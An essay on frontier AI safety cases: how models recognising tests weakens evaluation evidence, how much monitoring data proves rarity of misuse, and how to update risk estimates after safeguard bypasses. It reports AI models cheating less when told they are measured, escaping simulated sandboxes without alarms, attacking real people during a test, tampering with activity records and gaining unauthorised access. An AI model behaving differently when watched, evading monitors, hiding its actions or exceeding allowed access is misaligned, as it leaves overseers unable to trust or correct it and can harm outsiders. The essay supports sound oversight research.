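### When a model recognises a test

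In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than expected. In alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

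A model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. If it did, G2 in the chat model's safety case, "The deployed model passed the misuse tests", would still be true, but the developer could no longer infer from it that the safeguards work in ordinary use.

On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of evidence, passing a safety test scores 0.8 if a safe system passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1. If the unsafe system recognises the test and passes with probability 0.85, the score falls to 0.05/1.75, or about 0.03. The pass is then almost worthless as evidence of safety, although the test report looks the same.

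The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. To judge that, a developer would first need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so just as often, the suspicion does not distinguish tests from real use, and the tests may be a fair guide. If it almost never does, only about 4% of the tests resemble ordinary use in this respect, or about 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model passed all 40, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 7%.

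Experiments on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested have given mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was for changed performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

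In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) found a different pattern in Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer who had shown that Fable 5.1 behaved much the same with or without the line could not have assumed this of Fable 5.2.

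Tests can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, and a developer has to measure the difference for each version. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of audit transcripts they connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. A safety case needs that information so that readers can tell which way to correct the test results.

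Bad behaviour in a test is still a warning even if the model thinks the situation is unreal. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. If a developer disregards failures because the model suspected a test, the developer should also disregard passes where the model suspected one.

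### How much can monitoring prove?

Data from real use avoid part of this problem, but it takes a lot of data to show that something is rare. Suppose reviewers check *n* independent conversations and find no serious misuse. If the true rate of misuse is *p*, and reviewers never miss a case, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability is only 5%:

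(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show that misuse is below 1 case per 100,000 conversations, the chat model's developer would therefore need about 300,000 reviewed conversations without a single case. If reviewers catch only 60% of cases, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), and the developer needs 500,000. If reviewers do find cases, the number rises further:

| Cases found | Conversations needed if reviewers catch every case | If they catch 60% |
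|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 470,000 | 790,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1.05 million |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 1.75 million |

With 2 million conversations a week, the chat model produces 500,000 in less than two days, but reading them at three minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. The developer would have to use software for most of the screening and measure how much the software misses. AISI did this when it used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. It checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, and it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

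A catch rate of 60% also widens the gap between the chat model's two claims about misuse. Suppose the feed screens every conversation and shows 8 confirmed cases in a week. G3 is true because it covers only confirmed cases and the limit is 20. But the 95% upper bound on all misuse that week is about 24 cases, or 1.2 per 100,000 conversations, so the week's data do not establish G1. At 8 confirmed cases a week, the developer would need three weeks of data to bring the bound below the limit.

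Those three weeks are useful only if the rate of misuse stays the same. Suppose reviewers find nothing in 500,000 conversations, of which 450,000 took place before someone published the bypass on 10 May and 50,000 after. Only the 50,000 later conversations reflect the new situation, and they give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, even though the full 500,000 would seem to meet it. The developer should therefore restart the count after a bypass or a new tool, as well as after a major update. A specialised model with 20,000 conversations a week would then need 25 weeks to collect 500,000, and the developer might replace it before then.

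The calculation also assumes that conversations are independent. If 300,000 conversations come from 30,000 people who each have ten, and anyone who misuses the model does so every time, there are only 30,000 independent observations and the upper bound is again 1 in 10,000.

The catch rate can change too, particularly when the monitor has to catch the model itself misbehaving. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do. The monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version without its usual protections, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions,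 so monitoring remains useful. But a developer shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on one version applies to the next. If the chat model's rate fell from 60% to 30%, the developer would need a million conversations without a case instead of 500,000.

The model must not be able to edit the monitoring records, and a developer who relies on them should be able to show this. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity, although METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

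Counting cases takes too long for the most serious harms. If the limit were one case in a billion conversations, the chat model's developer would need 3 billion conversations without a case, which would take almost 29 years. The developer would need evidence that can be gathered without waiting to see whether harm occurs.

### Updating a risk estimate during deployment

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much time and effort it takes to get past the safeguards. In their example, a developer pays a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each person needs and puts the results into a model of how much the AI assistant helps an amateur attacker.

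The model compares the risk with and without the assistant. For each situation, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the probability that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The assistant's contribution is the risk with the assistant and its safeguards minus the risk with no assistant. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, because it would make the contribution negative.)

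Safeguards reduce the risk by using up the attacker's time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

An attacker who makes *r* harmful requests at a rate of *Q* per week needs *r/Q* weeks for the requests, plus *E(r)* weeks to get past the safeguards, and those extra weeks bring the attacker no closer to success.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 people a year attempt an attack and each gives up after 20 weeks. Without the assistant, 0.1% succeed. With an unprotected assistant, 0.2% would succeed within 8 weeks and 1% within 20. If getting past the safeguards takes 12 weeks, attackers have 8 weeks left for the attack, so 0.2% succeed, and the assistant adds 0.1 successful attacks a year. If a published bypass cuts the 12 weeks to zero, the assistant adds 0.9 successful attacks a year. The developer can calculate this on the day the bypass appears, before any attack has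 taken place.

After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and searches social media and black markets for bypasses others have found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the agreed threshold, the developer must correct this within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary but check it with a simulation in which a bypass suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The simulated risk takes three months to cross the threshold because amateurs need a long time to prepare an attack.

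The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so in this simulation the developer has two months to notice it. An incident at Anthropic shows how easily a developer could fail to notice a problem. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three other incidents on 30 July, but missed this one. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

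Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was thorough but came about seven months after the event. With a delay that long, the three months in the simulation would have run out before the developer's month began.

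The incident also shows why a safety case needs to record both when each problem occurred and when it was discovered. Readers who saw only the August discovery date would think that nothing had gone wrong in January, while the January date alone might suggest that Anthropic had known and done nothing for seven months.

Clymer and colleagues' argument includes the claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. One reason they gave, in 2025, was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason is now less certain, because Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. Their second reason was that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help amateurs cause large-scale harm, so the claim may still stand, but with less support. The first reason should have had a validity condition, such as "No deployed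 model reliably recognises tests", so that someone would reconsider it when the condition no longer held.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation also doesn't suit attacks that take only a few days or need only a few answers, because these could do their damage before the developer responds. It is better for detecting a large rise in risk, such as the ninefold rise in the invented example, than for proving that risk is just below a limit.

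### Evidence from training and design

Test results are weak support when the model may recognise the tests, so a safety case also needs evidence about how the developer built the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. For an AI model, such decisions could include changing its training to limit what it knows about dangerous weapons.

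For example, the chat model's developer could record which dangerous material it removed from the training data. That evidence does not depend on how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. It also stays the same until the developer retrains the model, but it can lose its relevance sooner. If version 4.1 can search the web, it may find the removed material.

Frontier AI safety cases will have to rely on tests more than aircraft safety cases do. Engineers can calculate how much force an engine's fan blade will withstand, but nobody can calculate from the training data which requests a model will refuse.

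Feakins and colleagues apply their approach in a GSN case study with two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. The other involves abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They present the case study as a basic illustration, so it shows how to organise such an argument but not whether the argument would hold for a real model.

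The University of York's BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument similarly treats the AI model as one part of a whole system that also includes the product around it and the people who use it. This helps when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. If the chat model gains web access or a new group of users, a safety case for the whole system already contains a claim that the change affects, while a safety case for version 4.1 alone might not.

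Lee and colleagues focus on making arguments reusable. They classify the types of claim, argument and evidence in AI safety cases and provide templates for common problems, including updating and re-releasing a model. They also envisage three connected tools: one that updates the safety case after each round of tests, one that lets a regulator or other outside body check it, and a registry that stores approved versions. The registry would preserve much of the history auditors need.

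The case study for these templates is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which are companies' bids for contracts. It is a useful test, but the system has a much narrower task than a public chat model. A chat model's safety case would have to cover far more uses and many more people trying to defeat the safeguards. Standard templates would save time in writing that case but would not supply the missing measurements.

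### What to add to the seven needs

The record needs six more things to address the problems above. Five each extend one of the seven needs, and the sixth, control over who can see the evidence, is new.

| What to record | Need it extends | Example for the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Tested setup | Validity condition | Version 4.1 without web access, with the safeguards in use on 1 March |
| Test recognition | Validity condition | How often the model suspects a test, in tests and in real use |
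| Catch rate | Data link | Reviewers find 60% of cases, as measured on version 4.1 |
| Two dates | History | Feed stopped on 6 July; staff noticed on 14 July |
| Who can see the evidence | None | Only the regulator can see the prompts that defeated the safeguards |
| Response fixed in advance | Response with an owner | Head of safety limits access to verified users within 24 hours of confirming a bypass |

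The record of the tested setup has to include more than a version number. If the developer also records the tools, the instructions given to the model and the safeguards, software can compare each with the deployed service. Adding web access would then put G2 in doubt the same day, even though the version number was still 4.1.

Confidentiality matters more for frontier AI because some evidence is dangerous to publish. A list of prompts that defeat the chat model's safeguards would help a regulator judge the tests, but it would also help attackers. If the developer left the list out, readers of the public safety case would not know that anything was missing. A better method is to show that the list exists and state who has examined it. The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, so that the regulator can check that it received the right file.

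The record should also state how much the reviewer saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is a good sign. However, "reviewed by METR" could suggest that the reviewers had checked the underlying data, so a label such as "METR read the internal report" would be more accurate.

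A safety case should define the response as precisely as a conditional certificate defines its fallback levels, and should also set a deadline. If the developer had promised before 10 May to restrict access within 24 hours of confirming a bypass, a regulator could check whether it kept that promise.

Setting a minimum response and a deadline for it still leaves room for judgement. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards because safety cases are supposed to be flexible and depend on context, which is a good reason not to fix every detail. The developer should also set a deadline for noticing problems, for example by promising to search for new bypasses every day. Otherwise, it could respond on time to everything it notices and still act months after a problem first appeared.

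### Better evidence or better notation?

Some researchers doubt that developers should spend much effort on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss the view of Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion may look for support and overlook problems. Feakins and colleagues share part of this concern and warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. But they reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

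Greenblatt is right about the priority, because the largest uncertainties about frontier models come from missing measurements, which no notation can supply. A field for test recognition would stay empty until someone measured how often the model identifies real use as a possible test and how that changes its behaviour. This requires repeating experiments like Hsu and Arnesen's for each new version. Similarly, the calculation for the chat model is only as reliable as its 60% catch rate, which the developer can check by hiding known examples of misuse among the conversations reviewers see.

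Notation still affects which measurements people think to make. Clymer and colleagues stated as a separate claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment, and listed their reasons. Anyone who reads AISI's results can therefore find the reason that needs re-examining. If Clymer and colleagues had written only that the model passed its tests, they would have made the same assumption, but readers would have had to notice it themselves.

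The two kinds of work also take very different amounts of time. Adding the tested setup and a date to 50 test reports might take a few days, while measuring how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested could take a research team months. A developer should do the quicker work first and spend most of its resources on the measurements.
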